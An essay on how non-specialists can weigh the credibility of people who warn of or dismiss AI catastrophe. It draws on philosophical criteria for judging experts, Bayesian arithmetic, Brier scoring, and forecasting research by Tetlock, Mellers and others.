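# How non-specialists can judge the conduct of those who warn of, or dismiss, AI catastrophe

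## The non-specialist's problem and the criteria philosophers have proposed

People disagree sharply about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Proponents consider the risk serious, while skeptics consider it negligible or think the case for it is weak. The technical arguments concern how machine-learning systems acquire goals, how quickly their abilities will grow, and whether people could correct or shut down a system that outperformed them. Non-specialists, meaning readers without training in the field (academic writers also say "novices" or "laypeople"), can follow some of these arguments but cannot judge who is right.

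Many of the people involved state their view as a p(doom), the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current systems, says 10 to 20%, and adds that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, thinks the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that the figures are not strictly comparable, because people differ in what they mean by "doom" and in the conditions and deadlines they attach to it. Still, it is hard to see what definition could reconcile Yampolskiy with LeCun. Following the better-qualified speaker doesn't help either, since Hinton and LeCun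 shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Non-specialists can still decide whom to believe from facts about the speakers, without judging the claims themselves. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much this second-order assessment can achieve.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is always blind. The layperson may end up with the truth, but has no good reason of their own for trusting this expert over that one. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic. He imagined a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other and who has no opinions in their field, or none worth relying on. The novice resembles a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and whether her eyesight is good. Goldman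 asked whether anything comparable is available for intellectual experts, and listed five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other putative experts;
- appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' past track records.

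Novices struggle to use the experts' arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and a novice cannot tell whether they are true. Goldman suggests looking at the pattern of the exchange instead. If one expert offers a rebuttal whenever her rival presents evidence, and the rival never manages to rebut hers, the novice can take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more, even without being able to judge the rebuttals. Goldman gives less weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert responds, because a well-coached speaker can be both quick and smooth.

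Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that debating performance deserves even that much. His example is a German television debate of January 2019 on whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harm health at levels near the legal limit. The chest physician Dieter Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited study after study. Viewers were baffled, and Köhler seemed slightly more convincing, although only Wichmann did research on the question and the great majority of researchers agreed with him.

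Counting how many experts hold a view is also less informative than it looks, as Goldman shows with elementary probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert would believe a hypothesis with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Learning that she believes it should double the odds a novice gives it, since 0.6/0.3 = 2. Now suppose a colleague agrees with her eight times in ten, whether she is right or wrong. His agreement contributes a factor of 0.8/0.8 = 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. If he had reached the same view independently, and were as reliable as she is, their combined testimony would multiply the original odds by 2 × 2 = 4. So a thousand signatures on an open letter about AI, for or against, may provide little more evidence than the opinions of the three or four people from whom the signers took their view, and a small group of independent judges can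 provide more.

Interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Interests do little to distinguish the two sides in the AI dispute. Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, runs the AI company Anthropic, and LeCun also runs an AI company.

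The remaining criterion is track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. A statement that only experts can judge today may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001 only astronomers could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently has some way of knowing that other people lack. This method is harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because the central claim becomes plain to everybody only if the catastrophe happens. Each year without one leaves most proponents' claims standing, since few of them named that year. But proponents and skeptics also make many predictions about what AI systems will or will not be able to do by some date, and these can be checked when the date arrives.

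### Anderson's four-part scheme

Goldman ended without much confidence in the novice's prospects. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was far more hopeful. She asked in what sense voters govern if they cannot evaluate the science behind a policy. She answered that they can evaluate the scientists, and that a high school education and a web connection are enough to do so. Her scheme has four parts, three about the individual speaker and the last about the field as a whole.

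*Expertise* depends on training and standing. Anderson ranks speakers on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to leaders of the field in question, and gives testimony steeply increasing weight across the top three.

*Honesty* is the disposition to say what one believes without misleading by selection. The signs against it are:

- conflicts of interest, such as money from people with a stake in the claim;
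- past scientific dishonesty, which covers plagiarism, faked data, and repeatedly citing research that does not support the point;
- misleading statements, for example cherry-picked data or quotations out of context;
- persistently misrepresenting opponents' arguments, or falsely accusing them of dishonesty.

*Epistemic responsibility* means handling evidence and objections properly. It is distinct from expertise and honesty, because a learned and sincere person may still refuse to listen. Anderson locates it in accountability to other inquirers. Someone who persists in a claim while ignoring informed counterarguments is dogmatic, and someone who also expects the public to accept the claim on their say-so is arrogant. The signs against a speaker here are:

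- evading peer review: refusing to share data for no good reason, describing methods too thinly for others to repeat the work, not submitting to peer-reviewed journals, or taking ideas to the press or to politicians before making the case to experts;
- dialogic irrationality, her term for repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation;
- promoting crackpot theories in other fields, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS;
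- voluntarily associating with crackpots, by publishing their work or placing one's own in their venues.

Dialogic irrationality is the most original item, because a reader can detect it from the form of an exchange alone. If a creationist says there are no transitional fossils, a paleontologist lists several, and the creationist repeats that there are none, even a reader who knows nothing about fossils can see that the creationist has not answered. The crackpot signs need more care. Anderson restricts them to theories that the general public knows to be baseless, since laypeople cannot recognise the others. This restriction matters a great deal in the AI dispute, because the public does not know either fears of AI catastrophe or confident dismissals of it to be baseless. A reader who marks a speaker down for associating with "doomers" or "deniers" has therefore assumed the answer to the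 question in dispute.

The last criterion is *consensus*. A layperson looks for surveys of the peer-reviewed literature, surveys of the trustworthy experts, and reports from bodies such as national academies. If nearly all of a diverse group of researchers have reached the same conclusion, the layperson should accept it despite a few dissenters and the occasional scandal.

### A test case with a consensus in it

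Anderson tried the scheme on human-caused climate change, using only the first few results of a simple web search and the pages they linked to prominently, and it worked well. Wikipedia led to a survey of the research literature in which 75% of papers endorsed the theory or took it for granted, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Another survey found that 97% of actively publishing climatologists thought human activity contributed significantly to warming. The Oregon Petition had 31,072 signatures against the theory, but only about 1,400 were from people claiming a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled thirty of these people and found one active researcher.

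The two sides also behaved differently. When critics attacked a well-known reconstruction of the past thousand years' temperatures, the US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the substance. One of the original researchers corrected the errors and published new work using better data. The critics kept alleging fraud in the 1998 paper and ignored the investigation, the corrections and the new work.

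The last part of the scheme cannot be applied to AI catastrophe, because there is no consensus. Anderson says a layperson in that situation should suspend judgment. That is defensible, and a reader who wants only a verdict on the size of the risk might reasonably stop there. But one can suspend judgment on the risk and still conclude that a particular speaker has forfeited a claim to be heard, or that another has earned some attention. These judgments matter because legislators and voters have to act in the meantime and will listen to somebody when they do.

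So honesty and epistemic responsibility are the parts of the scheme that remain useful for AI, but the climate example offers only limited support for them. Credentials, conduct and consensus all favored the same side in that case. The signs of irresponsibility appeared on the side that the consensus had already rejected, so the example cannot show whether they would have identified the right side without a consensus. Anderson did not need them to, since she used them mainly to establish whose agreement should count.

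### Objections to the scheme

In *Second-Order Assessment of Scientific Expert Claims and Sharing Epistemic Burdens*, George Kwasi Barimah (2022) objects that an ordinary education and a web search are not enough. High schools do not teach people to detect plagiarism or fabricated data, or to find out whether a scientist has withheld results from colleagues. Finding a consensus requires knowing which journals to read and how many papers must agree, which he regards as a skill learned in doctoral training.

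His case is a pair of Ebola vaccine trials planned for Ghana after the 2014 outbreak in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ghana had recorded no cases. The country's Food and Drugs Authority approved the trials and vouched for their safety. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, answered that the country was not ready and that the trials should not include children. Newspapers accused the scientists of smuggling the project in, and a rumour spread that the trials were designed to bring Ebola into the country. Parliament suspended the trials. Five months later it let them proceed, but they had lost momentum and never took place.

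Barimah finds that Anderson's scheme could have done very little to help a Ghanaian decide whom to trust. It ranks individuals by expertise, but in this case two institutions spoke, and the public could not see their members' separate views. The regulator had the legal mandate for drug safety, but that did not show it carried out the mandate well. The information Anderson relies on was not readily available online, and most people followed the affair on radio and television, where reporters sensationalised it.

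Part of this objection loses force when the subject is AI, because the leading proponents and skeptics write and speak at length under their own names, mostly in places anyone can search online. But checking still takes time, and prior loyalties can still distort the result. Anderson reports an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and strong credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called the risk high, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy expert, against 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%. Participants' views of the conclusion shaped how they judged the credentials. Someone who checks the conduct of AI commentators can make the same mistake, most easily by checking only one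 side.

Barimah proposes that experts do more to help the public judge them, by supplying their qualifications, track record and the state of opinion in their field along with their claims. He acknowledges that experts could supply false information, so he asks science journalists to check it. This may only pass the problem on to journalists. The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) writes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that reporters often lack the competence to assess what experts tell them.

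In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) grants that the proposed criteria separate good experts from bad ones, but argues that applying them properly takes expertise the novice lacks. To discount a consensus as groupthink, for instance, one must know how much scientists in that field ought to defer to each other, which varies between fields. People use the criteria all the time, but he thinks they use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will go on to trust more of them. He also argues that where a criterion is easy to apply, people have applied it and the dispute has ended. The disputes that last are therefore the ones in which both sides have credentials, plausible replies and some explanation for their opponents' successes.

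This is a serious argument, and the AI dispute looks very much like the kind he has in mind. It applies most strongly to judgments of quality, such as whose rebuttal was better or whose funding distorts more, and less to matters of record. A patient reader who knows no machine learning can look up whether a speaker ever replied to a named objection or acknowledged that a dated forecast failed. The selection point still applies to these checks, but in a milder form. Few prominent people in a long dispute will fail them badly, so the checks may show only differences of degree.

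Cormick and Edelsztein argue in *Scratching where it doesn't itch* that the climate case also makes the scheme look better than it is. Opponents of climate science typically deny that there is a consensus, so pointing to one answers them. Flat-Earthers and anti-vaccine campaigners admit the consensus but call it the product of a vast deception, so the same evidence is useless against them. AI catastrophe fits neither pattern, because there is no consensus to deny or explain away.

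### The markers, and how to score a forecast

Grundmann observes that signs of fraud, bias or evasion count against a speaker, but that their absence does not make expertise likely, because many honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject. He concludes that laypeople should rely on membership of the scientific community and on agreement within it, and that every other criterion has only marginal value. Scientists do not agree about AI catastrophe, so readers of that dispute have to judge how much the other criteria can help.

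The useful criteria are markers, meaning features of a speaker's public conduct that a non-specialist can check and that ought to show whether the speaker is epistemically responsible. The main ones are whether a speaker answers the strongest critics, admits mistakes, stays consistent or explains changes of mind, makes predictions that could turn out false, expresses confidence that fits the evidence, and submits their work to scrutiny. Only some of these come from Anderson's list. The ones about prediction draw more on Goldman's use of track records and on forecasting research, which has exact tools for judging predictions.

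One of these tools is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things to which she gives a 70% chance come true. (Goldman uses the same word for something else, the practice of rating a colleague by how far one agrees with him.) The other is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form it is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

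Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Three forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions about what AI systems will do next year, and five turn out yes. The cautious one says 50% every time. The other two agree on which five events are likely, and they are right about eight of the ten, with one miss in each group. One of them gives the likely events 80% and the unlikely ones 20%, while the bolder one gives them 100% and 0%.

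| Forecaster | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | Perfect: half the events happened | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | Perfect: four in five of the "80%" events happened, and one in five of the "20%" events | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16 |
| 100% or 0% | Poor: certain ten times, wrong twice | (8 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.20 |

The bold forecaster is overconfident but still scores better than the cautious one, because his forecasts are informative and hers, though perfectly calibrated, are not. A forecaster who knew as much as he does and was also well calibrated would score best.

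No such calculation is possible for a p(doom), because Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Hinton's 10 to 20% are estimates for an event that can happen at most once. If that event were human extinction, nobody would be alive to score them.

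## When good conduct is evidence of being right

Admitting an error makes a good impression, but it is evidence of a speaker's reliability only if reliable speakers do it more often than unreliable ones. If every commentator on AI admitted errors, a reader could not use these admissions to tell who was reliable.

### How much a marker is worth

The arithmetic is the same as for Goldman's agreeing experts. A marker's likelihood ratio is the share of reliable speakers who show it, divided by the share of unreliable speakers who show it. By Bayes' rule in its odds form, a reader who notices the marker multiplies:

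posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds, before checking, that the speaker is reliable, and the posterior odds are the odds after checking. The percentages in the examples that follow are illustrative.

Suppose 60% of reliable speakers and 30% of unreliable ones answer their critics. Reliable speakers are then twice as likely to answer, so if a speaker answers, even odds that the speaker is reliable become 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. If the speaker doesn't answer, even odds fall to 4 to 7, or about a 36% chance, because 40% of reliable speakers and 70% of unreliable ones don't answer.

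Three independent markers of this strength multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so even odds become 8 to 1. Markers are independent if, among reliable speakers, those who show one are no more likely to show another, and the same is true among unreliable speakers. If the three markers always occur together, the reader learns nothing from the second and third, and the odds stay at 2 to 1. Most cases probably fall between these two. For example, if 80% of the reliable speakers who answer critics also admit mistakes, and 60% of the unreliable ones do, the second marker multiplies the odds by only 1.33, so they reach about 2.7 to 1.

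Signs of good conduct very likely overlap a good deal. People who don't mind being corrected tend to answer critics, admit mistakes and explain changes of mind, but so do people whose colleagues expect this out of politeness. Five signs of openness in the same person may therefore all come from one habit.

The ratio also accounts for Grundmann's point that a reader learns much more from misconduct than from its absence. Suppose 1% of reliable speakers and 10% of unreliable ones deliberately misquote their opponents. Catching a speaker doing this divides the odds that the speaker is reliable by ten, while finding that a speaker doesn't do it multiplies those odds by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

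Some conduct that looks admirable is more common among people who are wrong than among people who are right. Creationists like to challenge biologists to public debates, and biologists often refuse, so in that dispute eagerness to debate is, if anything, a sign of being wrong.

### From reliability to being right about catastrophe

Even if the odds are 8 to 1 that a speaker is generally reliable, it doesn't follow that they are 8 to 1 that the speaker is right about AI catastrophe. To estimate the odds that the speaker is right, a reader has to know how much more likely reliable people are than unreliable ones to be right on this particular question.

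Experts may do no better than others on a particular question. Grundmann distinguishes being an expert from making a judgment that manifests expertise, and cites Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) similarly distinguishes authority from expertise. A person's authority on a question depends on how well-founded her belief about it is, but her expertise does not depend on this in the same way.

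The table shows how much the strength of the link between reliability and being right about catastrophe matters. It assumes even prior odds that the speaker is reliable, and that conduct is evidence about catastrophe only because it is evidence of reliability. With a strong link, reliable speakers are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. With a weak link, reliable speakers are right 60% of the time and unreliable ones still 50%.

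| Evidence about conduct | Chance the speaker is reliable | Chance of being right, strong link | Chance of being right, weak link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| One marker, ratio 2 | 67% | 77% | 57% |
| Three independent markers, ratio 8 | 89% | 86% | 59% |

With the weak link between reliability and being right, three good markers raise the chance that the speaker is right by four percentage points. Complete certainty that the speaker was reliable would raise it by only five.

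Good conduct may be only weak evidence of being right about AI catastrophe. People become reliable by finding out when they were wrong, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The best direct evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) forecast both near-term events and threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.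 Thirty-eight questions make a short record, and a longer one might separate the participants better. So far, though, the most accurate forecasters have not given notably higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks than the others.

Specialists thought the long-run threat from AI was more serious than superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, changed neither group's views much. Both groups had a reasonable claim to be the more reliable one.

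### How people become public voices

The calculations so far started from even odds, as if the reader had drawn a speaker at random from all the experts. But readers mostly hear from people chosen by journalists, publishers and audiences, who don't choose for accuracy alone.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades testing this in politics and economics. According to a summary by Marquette University Law School, he tracked some 82,000 predictions by 284 experts, and the more famous experts did worse than the unknown ones. In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock concluded that the evidence supports the suspicion that the media choose voices to please the public. His experts were predicting the fates of countries, so the result may not fully apply to machine learning. If it partly applies, the starting odds that a well-known expert is reliable are worse than even.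 Suppose half the experts in a field are reliable, but the unreliable half are twice as likely to become well known. The odds that a well-known expert is reliable are then 1 to 2, and a marker twice as common among reliable experts as among unreliable ones only brings the odds back to even.

Fame also distorts what people remember of a speaker's predictions. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, Tetlock said that "hedgehogs", his name for experts who see the world through one big idea, are over-represented among those who made the most spectacular correct predictions of the past fifty years, but are clearly less accurate on average than "foxes", who draw on many ideas. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that foreseeing an extreme event can itself be a sign of poor judgment, based on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts printed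 in the *Wall Street Journal*. Forecasters who weigh the evidence properly seldom predict anything extreme, so many of those who correctly predict an extreme event predict extremes all the time. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that, in three years of the *Wall Street Journal*'s quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, the well-known experts who had big successes when they defied the majority were the worst forecasters over the long term.

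Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this effect in *Forecaster's Dilemma* by simulating 10,000 values of a quantity that averages zero and exceeds 1.64 about one time in twenty. One forecaster knew everything knowable in advance about each value. An "extremist" had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all the draws, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the other forecaster. On the highest twentieth of the values, the extremist had the smaller error, averaging 1.61 against 2.12. Anyone who judged the two only after something dramatic had happened would have preferred the worse forecaster.

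Lerch and colleagues address this by sorting cases by what the forecaster predicted rather than by what happened. To judge a commentator on AI this way, a reader would collect everything the commentator called likely and count how much of it came true, rather than pick a famous surprise and ask who foresaw it. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this result a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Anyone who confidently predicted it in 2022 deserves credit, but how much depends on what else they expected by 2025.

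### Difficulties with track records

Even a complete track record can mislead. The usual worry is that novices can't see or understand track records, but in *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang found that a community in a computer model could fail to identify its experts even when novices could do both.

Huang's simulated scientists try to estimate the bias of a coin. Each tosses it once per round and updates their beliefs, some with more random error than others. Each also averages in the beliefs of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses most accurately so far, and everyone can see everyone's record. Some consult only the top 5% of colleagues, while others consult anyone in the top half. For comparison, Huang ran a version in which the scientists rank one another the same way but rely only on their own tosses.

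Over 600 runs of the model, listening to the best performers made the scientists less accurate on average and greatly weakened the link between being accurate and being the person others consulted. Early on, some scientists have good records by luck. Others adopt their beliefs, and soon everyone believes much the same thing, so their records can no longer be used to tell them apart. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who says 72% does worse than one who says 70% by an average of only 0.0004 in squared error per toss. It would take more than 8,000 tosses for that gap to reach two standard errors.

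Huang tested two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited fifty rounds before consulting anyone, and a little when half of them chose whom to consult at random. Both remedies are hard to carry out in practice, since there is often pressure to heed prominent colleagues early, and no individual has a reason to be the one who listens to people with poor records. She also points out that a rival model by Bruner and Holman gives a more encouraging result. Its agents learn slowly whom to trust and find out only about the colleagues they consult, so they have less chance to converge on an early favourite.

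The model concerns scientists judging one another, but an outsider who trusts whomever a field most admires inherits their mistakes. It also gives readers reason to ask how many predictions an admired proponent's or skeptic's reputation rested on when others began to defer to them, because a few early successes can easily be luck. If a hundred commentators each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there would be a 96% chance that at least one got all five right.

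Huang sets aside some further problems that matter in real life. The best researchers may have worse records than their abilities warrant because they attempt the hardest questions, and experts may publicise their controversial beliefs and keep quiet about the safe ones. Someone who always expects things to carry on as they are can also build a good record, so a skeptic who has been right about nine alarms in a row may have noticed only that most alarms are false. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

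The most serious difficulty is that people can disagree about what counts as a success. Levy gives the example of a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but this doesn't show that the old ones needed replacing. Warnings about AI raise the same problem. If companies take precautions and no catastrophe follows, people who believed the warnings can credit the precautions, and skeptics can say there was never any danger.

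### Whether to give up the attempt

Levy takes these as reasons to stop looking for criteria that would let novices choose between experts. Besides the points above about expertise and lasting disputes, his argument depends on the idea of epistemic trespassing, where an expert settles questions in someone else's field on her own assessment of the evidence. A biologist who understands how viruses evolve usually can't say whether a lockdown is worth its costs, and should not expect others to defer to her if she tries. A novice who picks a winner between two experts is doing the same thing with less training. Levy concludes that novices' verdicts deserve less trust than trespassers', and that philosophers who offer novices criteria are encouraging bad habits.

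Some evidence from psychology supports his view. In *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, Martire, Neal and colleagues find that laypeople who evaluate experts at trials face substantial obstacles, including their own lack of knowledge and the difficulty of getting methods clearly explained. Most readers of the AI dispute face a further obstacle because, unlike jurors, they don't hear both sides in full.

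The best reply to Levy starts from his concessions that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony and that using them to extend existing trust adds some value. He denies that they can justify trust from the ground up, so that one could say this novice trusts well and that one badly. But Bayes' rule doesn't provide that justification either. It takes the reader's prior odds, whatever their source, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose one reader starts at 4 to 1 in favour of a speaker and another at 4 to 1 against. If both observe markers with a combined likelihood ratio of 8, the first moves to 32 to 1 in favour and the second to 2 to 1 in favour. They still disagree about how much to trust the speaker, but the second now leans towards trust.

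This works only if both readers see the same conduct and give it roughly the same weight. Levy would answer that they won't, because each will learn about it from sources they already trust. That objection is weaker for matters of record, such as a dated forecast. Looking those up isn't trespassing either, since the reader settles no question in machine learning. Levy has also since softened his view of trespassing. In *Mind the guardrails*, he and Varley argue that trespassers can defend themselves more often than philosophers have recognised, provided they also have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer.

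His point about lasting disputes does seriously weaken the markers as evidence, though, and the likelihood ratio lets us estimate by how much. If both sides have learned to behave well, a marker that once had a ratio of 2 may now have one of 1.1. Three independent markers of that kind multiply to 1.33, and because a speaker's reliability is only weakly linked to whether catastrophe will happen, they provide almost no evidence about catastrophe itself. The markers therefore give little reason to favor one well-behaved speaker over another. They are worth checking mainly because some speakers fail them badly, and a bad failure can still have a large ratio because it is rare among reliable people.

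People would still judge speakers if the criteria were abandoned. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) compare Goldman's list with psychological research on how people assess what others tell them. They find that people already consider past performance, majority opinion and the source's incentives, though with systematic lapses. Levy would rather change the environment in which people make these judgments, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts stand out from charlatans. In the AI dispute, anyone attempting this would first have to decide which commentators are reliable.

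## What forecasting research shows about open-mindedness and accuracy

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people who stay open to evidence are also right more often. They collect thousands of dated predictions, wait for the outcomes, and compare each forecaster's accuracy with what they know about that person. Most of this work concerns politics and economics. The results depend a good deal on whether researchers ask people how open-minded they are or observe how they behave.

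### Foxes and hedgehogs

Philip Tetlock gave his 284 experts questions with three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength at the next election, and asked them to assign a probability to each. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, he scored them on calibration and on discrimination, which rewards high probabilities for things that happen and low ones for things that don't. The experts barely beat a strategy that gives each answer one chance in three, which Tetlock called the chimp, but they did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that hard questions with only three answers make the chimp look better than it should, since nobody could lose points by predicting something absurd.

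Experts' accuracy varied reliably with their thinking style, but not with their experience or access to classified information. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book's figures, compares accuracy on a single scale, where higher is better. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, scored 0.015, random guessing scored −0.01, and hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, scored −0.025. A formula that cautiously projected each case's recent past into the future beat both kinds of expert, scoring 0.035. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own fields than outside them.

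Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs partly because of how they reacted to surprises. Tetlock calculated how much Bayes' rule required each expert to revise their beliefs after an unexpected result. According to Collins, foxes made about 59% of the required revision and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

Openness also made some forecasts worse. When Tetlock split the question of whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios, the experts' probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09, when they should have added up to 1. Even after the probabilities were adjusted to total 1, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Writing about AI catastrophe is full of detailed scenarios, and a fair-minded reader who takes each of them seriously could also give them too much total probability.

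Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) reports the argument that hedgehogs do better at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy would grow given a big stimulus. It replies that hedgehogs had long enjoyed the approval of peer reviewers and funders, and that Tetlock was the first to check their claims against hard data. The argument matters for AI because many proponents make conditional claims about what would happen if companies built systems more capable than people. Hedgehogs also do better in groups. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors went in different directions and cancelled out. Hearing several single-minded people who disagree may therefore be nearly as useful as hearing several balanced ones.

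A non-specialist can sometimes tell foxes from hedgehogs by their wording. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* says that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes often used "although" and "but" in their explanations. A Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock overstates the value of this clue when it advises that the expert who bores people with "howevers" is probably right, since foxes only narrowly beat random guessing.

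### What people say about their thinking and what they do

Tetlock found the difference between foxes and hedgehogs after looking through many characteristics of his experts, so it needed testing on new people. Psychologists have mostly tested a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's view and to revise it. They measure it with a questionnaire on which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence", an item listed in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*.

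*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) reports three online experiments. In the first, 183 people could view a scatter of coloured balls or symbols for four seconds at a time, as often as they liked. They then said which kind was most common and gave a range for the total number. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking looked more often and did better on both tasks. Scores on the questionnaire explained about 3% of the variation in correct choices and 8% of the variation in how often the range contained the true number. Other traits, including grit and enjoyment of thinking, predicted neither.

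In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of looks each of 220 people got, and the questionnaire no longer predicted accuracy. The open-minded participants in the first experiment had apparently done better because they gathered more evidence, not because they used it better. The experiment could not show whether open-minded people are also fairer to evidence against their own opinions, because participants had no prior opinions about the coloured balls.

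In the third experiment, which came closer to real forecasting, two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from a past season and could ask for up to ten facts about each game. People who scored higher on open-mindedness asked for more facts and did better on the six games that the stronger team won. They tended to do worse on the four upsets, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. This doesn't count against open-mindedness, because people who sensibly follow the evidence will tend to get upsets wrong. The upsets show that gathering evidence helps only to the extent that the evidence points to the right answer, and proponents and skeptics disagree about which evidence on AI does.

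A far larger test came from a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, between 2011 and 2015. Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues entered a team of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project, and won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 volunteers who each made at least 30 predictions in the first two years. The 199 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. Some forecasters were consistently more skilled than others. The 100 best and 100 worst, identified after 25 questions had closed, stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

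The table gives the correlations between accuracy and various facts about the forecasters. It also translates them into a more practical figure. If a reader compares two forecasters picked at random, the one who scores higher on a trait is also the more accurate with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. The formula assumes that both quantities follow a bell curve, so the percentages are approximate. The last three rows come from a later analysis of the same tournament by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues.

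| What the researchers knew about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score for actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 53% |
| Self-description as more fox than hedgehog | 0.09 | 53% |
| Intelligence tests | 0.22 | 57% |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 66% |
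| Number of forecasts per question (later analysis) | 0.32 | 60% |
| Small size of revisions (later analysis) | 0.45 | 65% |
| Accuracy on other questions (later analysis) | 0.75 | 77% |

Self-reported open-mindedness predicts accuracy barely better than a coin toss, with odds of 53 to 47, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Asking people whether they were foxes or hedgehogs was no more useful, and Mellers and colleagues did not count that result as statistically significant. The open-mindedness questionnaire is short and noisy, but the standard correction for noise raises its correlation with accuracy only from 0.10 to about 0.13. The volunteers also averaged 5.9 out of 7 on it, so their scores varied less than the public's would, and the true link may be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

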